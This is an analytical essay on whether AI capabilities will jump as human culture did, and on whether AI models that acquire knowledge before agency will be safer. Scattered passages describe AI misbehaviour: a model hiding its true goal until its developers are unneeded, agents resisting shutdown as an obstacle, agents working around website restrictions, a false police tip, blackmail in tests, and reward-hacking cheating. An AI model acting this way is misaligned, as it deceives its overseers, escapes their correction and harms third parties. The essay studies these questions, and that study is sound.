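In *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit says he thinks Pope has the history wrong, because animals had many ways to pass on what they had learned or built before humans existed. Parents teach, the young imitate, and beavers leave dams behind. About 10% of the neurons in some parts of a monkey's brain respond both when the monkey makes a hand movement and when it sees another animal make the same movement. These neurons look well suited to copying. If preserving what animals learned was so valuable and evolution had already produced the means to do it, it is strange that no species before humans gained the huge benefit.

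Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may instead have been the start of cultural evolution, in which ideas spread from brain to brain, change along the way and compete. He imagines a fantasy world in which repeating one short spell exactly makes an ancestor 50% fitter. Everyone already has the brainpower to learn the spell and pass it on, but nobody has discovered it yet. Its discovery would cause a sudden jump even though neither brains nor copying had improved. Since nobody knows whether the real history was like this, Kulveit thinks Pope cannot rule out something similar in AI.

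One commenter replied that without symbolic language, none of these older channels can carry much general knowledge. A young monkey can learn how to open a nut by copying its mother, but it cannot learn what lies beyond the next hill from her movements. On this view, culture began to grow rapidly when people started preserving knowledge faster than it was lost through death.

A threshold like this can turn a small change into a very large one. Suppose a group loses 12% of its knowledge in each generation and invents enough to replace 11%. Its knowledge shrinks by 1% per generation and almost vanishes over 1,000 generations, or about 20,000 years. If slightly better language cuts the loss to 10%, knowledge grows by 1% per generation and increases about 21,000-fold in the same time. This supports Pope's claim that brains could have improved smoothly while culture grew explosively. It also supports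 Kulveit's caution, because other processes that build on their own results could have thresholds too.

The jump was also slower than usually described, and may have been more than one event. Anatomically modern humans lived as foragers for most of their history, and their tools improved gradually. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago, at about 11.49 pm on the last day of the one-year calendar, and humans gained most of their power over other species after that. A reader of Pope's essay asked why another leap in ability came so long after culture began. A single lucky invention is unlikely to be the reason, because people started farming independently in several parts of the world. The warmer and more stable climate after the last ice age may have made farming practical, and larger populations then produced more ideas, neither of which requires a sudden improvement in the human brain.

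### Whether the history counts as evidence

Pope concludes from his explanation that if we understand why the human jump happened and the cause is absent from AI, we should not use evolution to forecast AI at all. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers need not worry that their cars will explode for the same reason.

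The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that people would not apply this standard if history had gone the other way. If civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and people had consciously tried to spread their genes, optimists would surely have found that reassuring, so he argued that the actual history should make people at least a little more worried. He added that if a leading manufacturer really had used landmines as hubcaps, that would be a good reason to trust manufacturers less.

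He is right that evolution provides some evidence, but it could be very little. Suppose someone starts with even odds that intelligence generally arrives in jumps, and thinks a human jump was 90% likely if it does and 60% likely if it doesn't. Learning that the human jump happened raises their probability from 50% to 60%. But if losing everything at death made a human jump 90% likely either way, as Pope's account suggests, the probability stays at 50%. The strength of the evidence depends on how complete Pope's explanation is, which Kulveit disputes.

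Pope accepts that AI could advance very quickly in other ways, such as by speeding up AI research or by gathering new data and training on it. He expects these processes to be less abrupt than the rise of culture and easier to study in advance. He also lists eight methods of making AI safe and eleven recent technical advances, and he expects none of the methods to conflict catastrophically with any of the advances.

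Mowshowitz replied that AI systems that do research or prepare data for other systems closely resemble humans who teach one another. Many fast copies of a human-level researcher might speed up progress enormously. He also pointed out that Pope's pairs involve models of roughly similar ability, whereas Soares predicts that safety methods will fail when models become much more capable. Pope's pairs are good evidence that ordinary technical changes do not ruin safety methods, but they provide much less evidence about a system far more capable than those studied so far.

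### What people value instead of fitness

Pope also rejects the comparison between human values and AI goals, in which Soares treats humans as a system that learned one set of habits in its original environment and kept them in a new one. Nobody living today learned to behave on the ancient savannah, because each brain learns from its own experiences and rewards, starting at birth. Pope therefore regards modern people as a new training run on new data. In his view, the difference between ancient and modern behaviour does not show how a single trained system would change in new circumstances.

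Mowshowitz finds this less comforting than Pope does. If people's values depend so heavily on what they experience while growing up, an AI system's goals may depend just as heavily on the details of its training, and developers keep changing those details.

Others deny that humans failed by evolution's standard. In the discussion of Kulveit's post, one commenter noted that there are about 8 billion people and only 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees. Critics answered that birth rates in industrial countries are now too low to replace the population, and that natural selection acts on genes, not species. The population figures show that a mismatch in motives has not stopped humans from multiplying so far, but not that people value fitness. Contraception shows how new options can separate what people want from what once spread their genes.

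The reversed order weakens this comparison in one respect. Apes could not have aimed at inclusive fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas a language model can describe what its developers want before it can do much on its own. But people have since learned the concept of fitness, and it has hardly changed what they want.

### The same jump in the opposite order

For human ancestors, the ability to learn by acting came long before the large store of knowledge that made it so powerful. Language models received the store first:

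| | Human ancestors | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing goals | Hundreds of millions of years before language | Weak in 2023, much stronger by 2026 |
| Lasting learning from their own experience | Lifelong | Very limited after training |
| Passing on what they learn | Limited before language | Easy: developers can copy weights exactly, and other models can read notes |
| Large store of accumulated knowledge | Last | First, from pretraining |

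The human jump therefore cannot happen again in the same way. In Pope's account, progress was slow because capable learners could not benefit from what earlier generations had learned. A language model has read a large share of what those generations wrote before it does its first task. GPT-4 had this advantage and still failed most errands on websites, so access to culture was not enough. Culture made such a difference to humans because they were already capable agents.

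AI could still make a sudden jump as humans did, but in the opposite order, by adding agency to a large store of knowledge. If models suddenly learned to act reliably, they could immediately use everything they had read, in every field. Time horizons suggest that models have been gaining this ability quickly, but not in a single leap. The best models' 50% horizon grew about 600-fold in less than four years after GPT-4, with several models in between.

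Whether this counts as "sharp" depends on the comparison. Developers had many chances to test each new model, but Soares's imaginary developers did not have those chances when their system changed. Human institutions, however, usually change over decades, so four years may be too short for laws and regulators to adapt.

### The missing piece

Language models may have a different bottleneck, their lack of continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* names continual learning as one area where humans are still superior to AI. In Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Dwarkesh Patel calls the lack a "huge huge problem" and says it will not be solved within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more hopeful.

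This bottleneck is much like the one Pope described. Kulveit pointed out that GPT-4 would forget a new idea as soon as the user opened another chat. In Pope's formula, human ancestors had a large *N* and an *f* close to zero. Deployed models have the opposite problem, because developers can copy everything in the weights but few lasting updates happen after training. Raising either number from near zero could produce a large jump.

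Many copies of one model could also share what they learn. If a company ran a million copies for a day and could combine everything they learned into one set of weights, the model would gain about 2,700 years of experience. People cannot merge their brains, so they have to explain things to one another, which is slow and loses a lot of detail.

But much of that experience would be repetitive, and a model would learn very little from the millionth request for the same spreadsheet formula. Developers also already preserve some of a model's experience by using its attempts at tasks in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model learned from 30 trillion tokens in pretraining and handles another 30 trillion each month in use. If it could learn from all of them, its data would double in the first month. This would be a big improvement, especially because records of real work show which actions succeeded,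 but it would not resemble the change from genes to culture, because developers' training is already vastly faster than natural selection.

Progress so far appears uneven and gradual. The best models began to improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers during 2026, but that is only one game. Agents gained little from feedback in the *Continual Learning Exam*.

A November 2026 experiment came closer to lasting learning. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes how a team led by Jiajun Fan gave a model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems. The model compared the answers it had finished with those that ran out of space, found a pattern of internal activity linked to the difference, and weakened that pattern in its weights. Its accuracy then rose by 6.6 percentage points on 490 new problems. A second, independent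 session also produced a significant improvement.

In another test, the researchers gave the model a damaged version of itself to repair. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, reports that larger models did better at this, and thinks the paper could be seen as a turning point. The result shows that a model can make useful, lasting changes to itself without an ordinary training run. But the change in the mathematics experiment probably helped the model finish its answers more than it taught the model new mathematics.

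Better tests could show whether models are abruptly gaining the ability to learn from experience. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on unfamiliar games. All use the same agent software and memory format, and the researchers plot how each model's results change from one episode to the next. If one generation of models barely improved between episodes and the next improved steeply across many games, Soares's forecast would look much more plausible.

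### Byrnes and brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain in order to make future AI safe, expects the abrupt change to come from a different kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the human brain proves that a fairly simple and much more powerful learning method exists. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which changed little between the common ancestor with chimpanzees and modern humans. The same brain design later produced farming, computers and rockets. An ordinary person can work out how to operate a new kind of robot in a few hours, without any change to that design.

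Byrnes expects that language models will never reach this level, though he says he could be wrong. He thinks that once researchers discover the brain's method, a single gaming chip might be enough to train a system with human-level ability. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might then take zero to 30 person-years of research. The *AI 2027* scenario, which assumes that language models keep improving, puts the same step at millions of person-years.

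Pope's objection does not apply to this forecast, because Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training and prefers to compare training with what a brain learns in one lifetime. In another 2025 essay, he argued that human progress depends on producing new ideas, judging which ones make sense and building on the good ones indefinitely. He thought the AI models of the time could produce new ideas but could not keep building on their own judgments. In his view, giving a model longer notes would not solve this, just as no set of notes could give a 15-year-old the expertise that comes from 20 years of work.

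Mathematics has since become a partial counterexample. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, then an unsolved problem, to show that a discovery can take a long time despite large rewards. A proof found with AI settled it in November 2026, which shows that AI can now go well beyond existing human knowledge in mathematics. But programs can check formal proofs, and Byrnes's argument is strongest where no such check exists. METR's finding that models designed no useful tests of AI ability supports his argument in such cases.

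The animal record fits Byrnes's argument less well. All mammals have a cortex, which he considers the main source of human intelligence, yet for about 200 million years none built anything like a civilisation. Either the human cortex differs in some important way, or a powerful learning method achieves little without accumulated knowledge. If mammals lacked only knowledge, a brain-like AI could get it from the internet within days. It would learn to act first and acquire human knowledge second, with almost no delay between the two. This is the only scenario here that follows the evolutionary order, and it could produce a faster jump than the human one.

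Nobody has built such a system, and Byrnes bases his figures on his own estimates of how the brain computes. In 2025 he guessed that one was probably still 5 to 25 years away. The delay could matter because early humans competed with animals that could not copy their language or tools. A brain-like AI would arrive in a world that already had highly capable language-model agents, whose developers would try to copy whatever made it work.

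## What knowledge arriving first says about the safety of later agents

For about two years after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the best AI models knew a great deal but could do little by themselves. Optimists concluded that people had overstated the dangers of AI, since such knowledgeable models did little harm on their own. They also concluded that later agents would be easy to direct, because the models inside them already understood what people value.

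### A quiet record

In *The conscience of AI*, an Oregon State University profile from his time as a doctoral student, Quintin Pope puts the probability of "pure AI doom" below 1%. He says experience has not borne out any of the worst-case scenarios, and that many arguments made before there was any AI worth arguing about turned out to be totally wrong.

In *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*, the writer Sarah Constantin (2023) gave a reason to expect little harm from language models. She accepted that it would be hard to give a powerful AI safe goals, but argued that AI becomes dangerous only when it pursues goals about the real world, which language models did not do. The blog The Deep Dish summarizes her view as the claim that agency is what makes people both powerful and dangerous.

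A system with goals about the real world needs a model of that world and has to predict the effects of its actions. It also has to keep the same goal when its concepts change. A traveller who swaps a paper map for a phone still wants to reach the same hotel, but a chess program trained on one way of writing down the board generally can't play from another. Constantin thought nobody knew how to build machines that pursue goals persistently, and she expected agentic AI to be more than ten years away.

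One reader replied that a model might already be capable of agency but show it only when a prompt requires it. Another answered that a model without agency would fail when given such a prompt. GPT-4's results on web errands mostly support the second reader. A third reader said that someone who thinks safe goals are hard to build should worry even if agents are a long way off.

In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin wrote that she no longer stood by the essay. She had assumed that hardly anyone would pay for difficult approaches such as AI-trained robots, but investors then put hundreds of millions of dollars into them. She now expected the industry to build full minds sooner or later. She still thought the models of the time lacked the kind of goal-seeking an AI would need to protect itself and gather resources.

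Her original argument therefore explains why language models have done little harm so far, but it doesn't make that record reassuring. If danger requires agency, models without much agency should do little harm, whether or not later agents turn out to be dangerous.

### How far the record should change anyone's mind

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the record should reassure us. In this table, the second column gives a starting probability for each possibility, and the third gives the chance of seeing a quiet record from knowledgeable models if that possibility is true. All the inputs are illustrative.

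| Possibility | Before | Chance of a quiet record | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge alone makes AI dangerous | 20% | 0.3 | 7% |
| AI becomes dangerous only once agency joins knowledge | 40% | 1 | 46.5% |
| AI poses no serious danger | 40% | 1 | 46.5% |

Multiplying the second and third columns gives 0.06, 0.4 and 0.4, which add up to 0.86. Dividing each by 0.86 gives the last column. The total probability of danger falls only from 60% to 53.5%, because the record counts against just one of the two dangerous possibilities.

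If *a*, *b* and *c* are the three starting probabilities and *k* is the chance of a quiet record when knowledge alone is dangerous, then

danger after a quiet record = (*ka* + *b*) / (*ka* + *b* + *c*)

Even if *k* were zero, so that the record ruled out danger from knowledge alone, the result would be 50%. The record should matter more to someone who had mainly feared knowledge. If that person started with probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%, their probability of danger would fall from 60% to about 38%.

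A quiet record from capable agents would be much stronger evidence. Suppose such a record also has a 0.3 chance of occurring if AI is dangerous in either way, and is certain otherwise. The probability of danger would then fall from 53.5%, the figure in the last column of the table, to about 26%.

Claude models acting as agents have worked around restrictions on real websites, though with little known harm. Such incidents are evidence that AI is dangerous only if they are more likely in a world where it is dangerous than in one where it isn't. Someone who thinks every new technology has such faults will learn little from them.

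Some sceptics also point out that the people who warned about AI did not predict how large the gap between intelligence and agency would be in this period, and argue that their other forecasts therefore deserve less trust. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has conceded part of this in a comment quoted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023). He says that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. This is a good reason to doubt their forecasts of the path AI will take, but a weaker reason to doubt their claims about what a very capable agent would do, because this period did not test those claims.

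### Agents that start with expert knowledge

In 2024 one forum writer responded to the lack of serious trouble from AI so far by noting that the traditional arguments about dangerous AI were mostly about agents, and that they still apply if someone builds capable ones. The writer added that knowledge arriving before agency could make matters worse. People had once expected the first goal-seeking machines to be ignorant and bad at planning, with about as much influence as an unimportant person, so there would have been time to watch them fail. If knowledge comes first, a new agent can use expert forecasts and plans as soon as it has a goal.

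The writer called this a "planning overhang", by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which plenty of computing power already exists when someone finds the software to exploit it. Some safety research could make the overhang larger. Suppose people plan at a level of 100, and a better understanding of language models raises the models' planning from 80 to 110. People gain 10, while a future agent that depends on the model for all its planning gains 30. The writer therefore suggested speeding up research on agents and slowing work on planning tools, so that agents would arrive before the overhang grew too large.

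This has since become less worrying because agents improved over several generations of models, and people were able to watch the early ones fail. The overhang would matter again if models suddenly gained an ability they still lack, such as continual learning.

The writer was right that people would not stop at tools. Within weeks of getting access to GPT-3 in June 2020, programmers connected it to a command line and tried to make it act by itself. An agent that can do a job is also worth more than a chatbot that describes it. Developers could in principle have avoided danger by never building agents, but nobody with a leading model chose to do so.

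### Giving goals in plain English

In a thought experiment by Yudkowsky, someone tries to use a wish-granting machine to save their mother from a burning building. The request specifies only that she should end up farther from the building's centre, so the machine throws her out. Soares gave a similar example in a 2017 talk, using a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room.

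Matthew Barnett thinks GPT-4 made these stories much less realistic. He discusses what MIRI called the value identification problem, which is how to distinguish valuable outcomes from bad ones for an advanced agent. Human values are complicated, so a programmer who tried to write them as a formula would leave something out. GPT-4 learned a good approximation of them from text. Anyone can describe an outcome to it and ask whether it is good, and Barnett thinks its answers are nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's.

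He stresses that people can access this knowledge. A machine's perfect understanding of human values would be no use to anyone if the machine lied about them or stayed silent. GPT-4 gives its judgments openly and usually does what a user means, not just what the words literally require.

Barnett suspects that MIRI's researchers expected machines to understand language only just before they became generally intelligent, too late for it to help make them safe. In that case, developers would have had to specify a goal mathematically for a system that couldn't understand a sentence. Because language models acquired knowledge before agency, developers can describe the goal in English and check how a model interprets it before giving it much power to act.

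A person can fail to carry out a request because the request was badly specified or because they don't want to do it. Barnett's evidence is about bad specification, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. A year later he wrote that his careless language had led many readers to misunderstand him on this point. He restated his view as a claim about behaviour, that language models do not usually follow instructions to a rigid and destructive extreme.

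Agents have mostly continued to behave as Barnett described. Claudius, for example, was instructed to make a profit, and its main fault was giving customers too much, not pursuing profit ruthlessly. The model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police was an exception. It was more like Mickey's broom, because it followed its instructions without accounting for the real detectives who read the tip forms. It very likely had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it.

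### The case for easy control

Pope and his co-author Nora Belrose were even more optimistic in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes (2023) quotes their main arguments in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. They argue that parents can shape children only from outside, through role models, rewards and punishments, yet most children grow up reasonably decent. Developers have much better tools, because they can see and directly adjust every weight in a model, and can reset its memory to repeat an experiment as often as they like.

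Pope and Belrose also argued that training would tend to remove a secret plan to kill people. The parts of the network that maintained the plan would contribute nothing to the model's performance, so the training algorithm would repurpose them to improve it.

Byrnes points out that people can keep a secret desire for years, through millions of unrelated thoughts, without their brains overwriting it. He expects powerful AI to learn in a more brain-like way, and says most of the essay would not apply to such AI. For systems trained much like language models, he finds many of the optimistic claims plausible, but also many pessimistic ones. Belrose replied that the argument does not require a language model, only that developers can directly optimise the system's internal workings.

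Soares, in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, objected that having a model's weights is very different from understanding them, and that research into how models work is slow. Byrnes gives the example of a model that reliably answers "apple" to some prompt. It might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it did not answer "banana", whereas the engineers who designed an aeroplane could probably explain quite quickly why it pitches to the left in thin air.

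Good tools also help only if people use them. Byrnes expects that even if a safe method were easy and well known, some people would deliberately build a strongly goal-driven AI to make money, to fight a war or just to see what happens.

### Knowing values and holding them

MIRI's researchers did not accept that GPT-4 had solved much of their problem. Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had always expected a superintelligent machine to predict people well. He thought the hard part was making it prefer what people prefer. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful if such a machine could work but don't address the reason it can't. Soares likewise said that an AI could obviously learn about human values by reading Wikipedia, and that "the hard bit is in making it care".

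Bensinger argued, as Soares did in his forecast of a sharp left turn, that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad goals. Suppose developers try to make an AI that wants to create as many diamonds as possible, but it ends up wanting to calculate the digits of pi. If it realises that making diamonds is the best way to keep its developers happy, it will make diamonds throughout training. Training then could not distinguish it from an AI with the right goal.

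Critics replied that developers can penalise bad behaviour in training as strongly as they like. A model that learns never to lie will lose reward when it refuses to lie to a murderer, so it learns the exception, and its values become more detailed over time. This works for any difference in values that shows up in behaviour during training. It does not work for the diamond-maker, which behaves just like a well-meaning AI until it no longer needs its developers.

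Greater knowledge may not favour good goals over bad ones either. One alignment researcher argued that a model with a better understanding of the world can represent every goal more easily, including bad ones. Suppose a good goal takes 30 bits of information to specify, a bad goal that produces the same behaviour takes 25, and each extra bit halves the chance that training produces a goal. The bad goal is then 32 times as likely. If more knowledge cuts both figures by ten bits, it is still 32 times as likely. Nobody has measured such quantities for real goals, and the reasoning assumes that training favours simple goals in this way. But it shows why we can't conclude that a model will have our values just because it understands them.

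Soares also doubted that giving sensible answers to moral questions is enough to guide a very powerful system. A model may know whom to call when a friend is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but a powerful agent would search vast numbers of plans for the ones that score best. Suppose a judge of these plans wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and its errors are independent. If the agent proposes 1,000 harmful plans, the judge has about a 63% chance of approving at least one, and with 10,000, it is almost certain to approve at least one. A judge that is reliable enough for everyday requests can therefore fail against an agent that searches for its mistakes.

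One critic compared Barnett's solution to phoning a stranger to ask what is good, which would also take very little code. Others replied that a stranger would be slow and would not understand the situation, whereas a language model inside an agent has all the context and works at the agent's speed. This is an advantage of having knowledge before agency, but it doesn't settle whether the agent will act on the answer.

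Imperfect values might also be good enough. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* compares AI motives to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes on doctored pictures that would not fool a person. The essay is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with imperfect values could be safe, but it still calls relying on strange drives in a smarter-than-human system extremely dangerous.

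### Whether long tasks bring wanting

The models of 2023 seemed to want very little, but Soares (2023) argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that more capable ones would want more, contrary to what optimists hoped. By his definition, an AI "wants" an outcome if it keeps steering toward it from many starting points and past many obstacles, whether or not it feels anything. A blender does not want to blend apples, but people might reasonably start to say that it did if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

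On this definition, models in 2023 failed at long tasks for the same reason they seemed not to want things. A long project keeps running into unexpected problems, and an agent that drifts toward a new target at each one will not finish. The risk of drifting accumulates as other errors do. An agent with a 5% chance of losing its goal at each of 50 obstacles will reach the end less than 8% of the time. Training for long tasks should therefore produce agents that keep returning to their target. Soares adds that a person who tries to shut such an agent down is one more obstacle, which connects his argument to instrumental convergence.

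He also thinks the target may not be the one the developers intended. That claim needs separate evidence, because an agent could very persistently pursue exactly what its user asked for.

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) gives some support to the link between doing long tasks and staying on course. It compares agents' results on simple tests of abilities such as persistence and adaptability with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. An adaptability test based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other simple tests had correlations above 0.8. But more capable models tend to do better on almost any test, so two abilities can rise together without one causing the other. An adaptability test also doesn't show whether an agent has a goal outside the test.

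Critics of Soares expected agents to manage long tasks without such goals. One predicted that AI would be able to write a book with plenty of foreshadowing but would not pursue goals across unrelated situations. Another compared a language-model agent to a short-sighted employee whose manager keeps assigning the next job. The manager has the long-term aim, and for an AI agent, the surrounding software and human users can supply it. A defender of Soares answered that an agent whose wants are set by its prompt still wants something, and that such an agent could be very safe.

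The evidence from 2026 best fits this narrower kind of wanting. As agents' time horizons grew, they became more likely to get past obstacles, including some that should have stopped them. But in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, they kept to their assigned exercises. Soares was right that persistence would come with longer tasks, but agents have not yet shown the lasting goals of their own that make his conclusion so alarming.

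A later reviewer of his post suggested three ways a persistent agent could still be safe. It could want to be honest and helpful strongly enough to put this first when it conflicts with its other goals. Its goals could take a form that never makes betraying its users look attractive. Or people could keep humans in the loop and avoid building agents that carry out long projects alone. Developers have largely given up the last option, so safety now depends mainly on the other two.

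### Predictors that change what they predict

Jan Kulveit's *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (2023) describes a way for a model to become less passive without any reward for finishing tasks. It uses the theory of active inference, which treats perception and action as two ways of making predictions match sensations. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can revise the expectation or put on a coat. In people, some expectations are fixed, so they work like wants.

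During pretraining, a language model can only revise its predictions. But once people use it, its words also end up on web pages and in conversation, and later models learn from them. Suppose people use a certain explanation of a formula 10% of the time, a model uses it 30% of the time, and the model writes a fifth of all new text on the subject. The explanation then appears in 14% of that text, which is slightly closer to the model's own rate, so a later version with the same habit will predict the new text a little better than the old.

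In 2023 this feedback was slow, because developers trained new models only occasionally and on old data. In *Bridging Predictive Minds*, Kulveit says that models otherwise fit the theory quite well but lacked a tight loop between acting and seeing the results. He said that live internet access and continual learning, among other things, could tighten it. He expected tighter feedback to make models more aware of themselves, since a system that affects its surroundings needs to work out which effects are its own. But he cautioned that this would not make a model "want" anything in the usual sense, or turn it into an agent with a goal.

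Developers have since tightened the loop between a model's actions and what it observes, though not quite in the way Kulveit had in mind. An agent now sees the result of each action within seconds, but its weights usually stay fixed, so the feedback does not train it to make its predictions come true. Reinforcement learning does change the weights, but in response to reward. Kulveit identified the missing connection correctly, but his forecast that prediction alone will lead models to change the world to match their predictions is still largely untested. Continual learning on live data would be a much better test.

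### What survives reinforcement learning

Knowledge arriving before agency is good for safety if agents keep the character that models acquire from human writing, because developers can examine and improve that character before the model can do much. But if rewarding models for finishing tasks replaces that character, a chatbot's good behavior is little evidence of how the agent that developers build from it will behave.

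Some of a model's earlier character survives later training. Tice and colleagues found that the effects of text about AI persisted, and Anthropic made blackmail rarer in its tests partly by training on stories about admirable AI. The text a model is trained on can therefore make its behavior with tools better or worse.

In the running-total exercise, earlier mistakes did not disrupt the models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. These models behaved less like text predictors and more like systems trying to get the right total. A similar change could make an agent both more reliable and harder to stop.

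In MacDiarmid's experiment at Anthropic, the effect of rewarding a model for cheating depended on whether it had learned from text to associate cheating with bad character. Standard safety training fixed the resulting misbehaviour only in chats, which suggests that a model's good behaviour in chats is a poor guide to how it will act as an agent.

These results support Barnett's view that knowledge of human values gives developers something to work with that they would not have had if agency had come first. But they also support Soares's concern, because even in a model with this knowledge, training for results can bring out persistence or cheating that a chatbot never showed. Most of the evidence comes from small models or one company's tests. A stronger experiment would start with several copies of the same pretrained model, give each a different amount of reinforcement learning on long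 tasks, and compare how they behave when a task conflicts with the values they describe.
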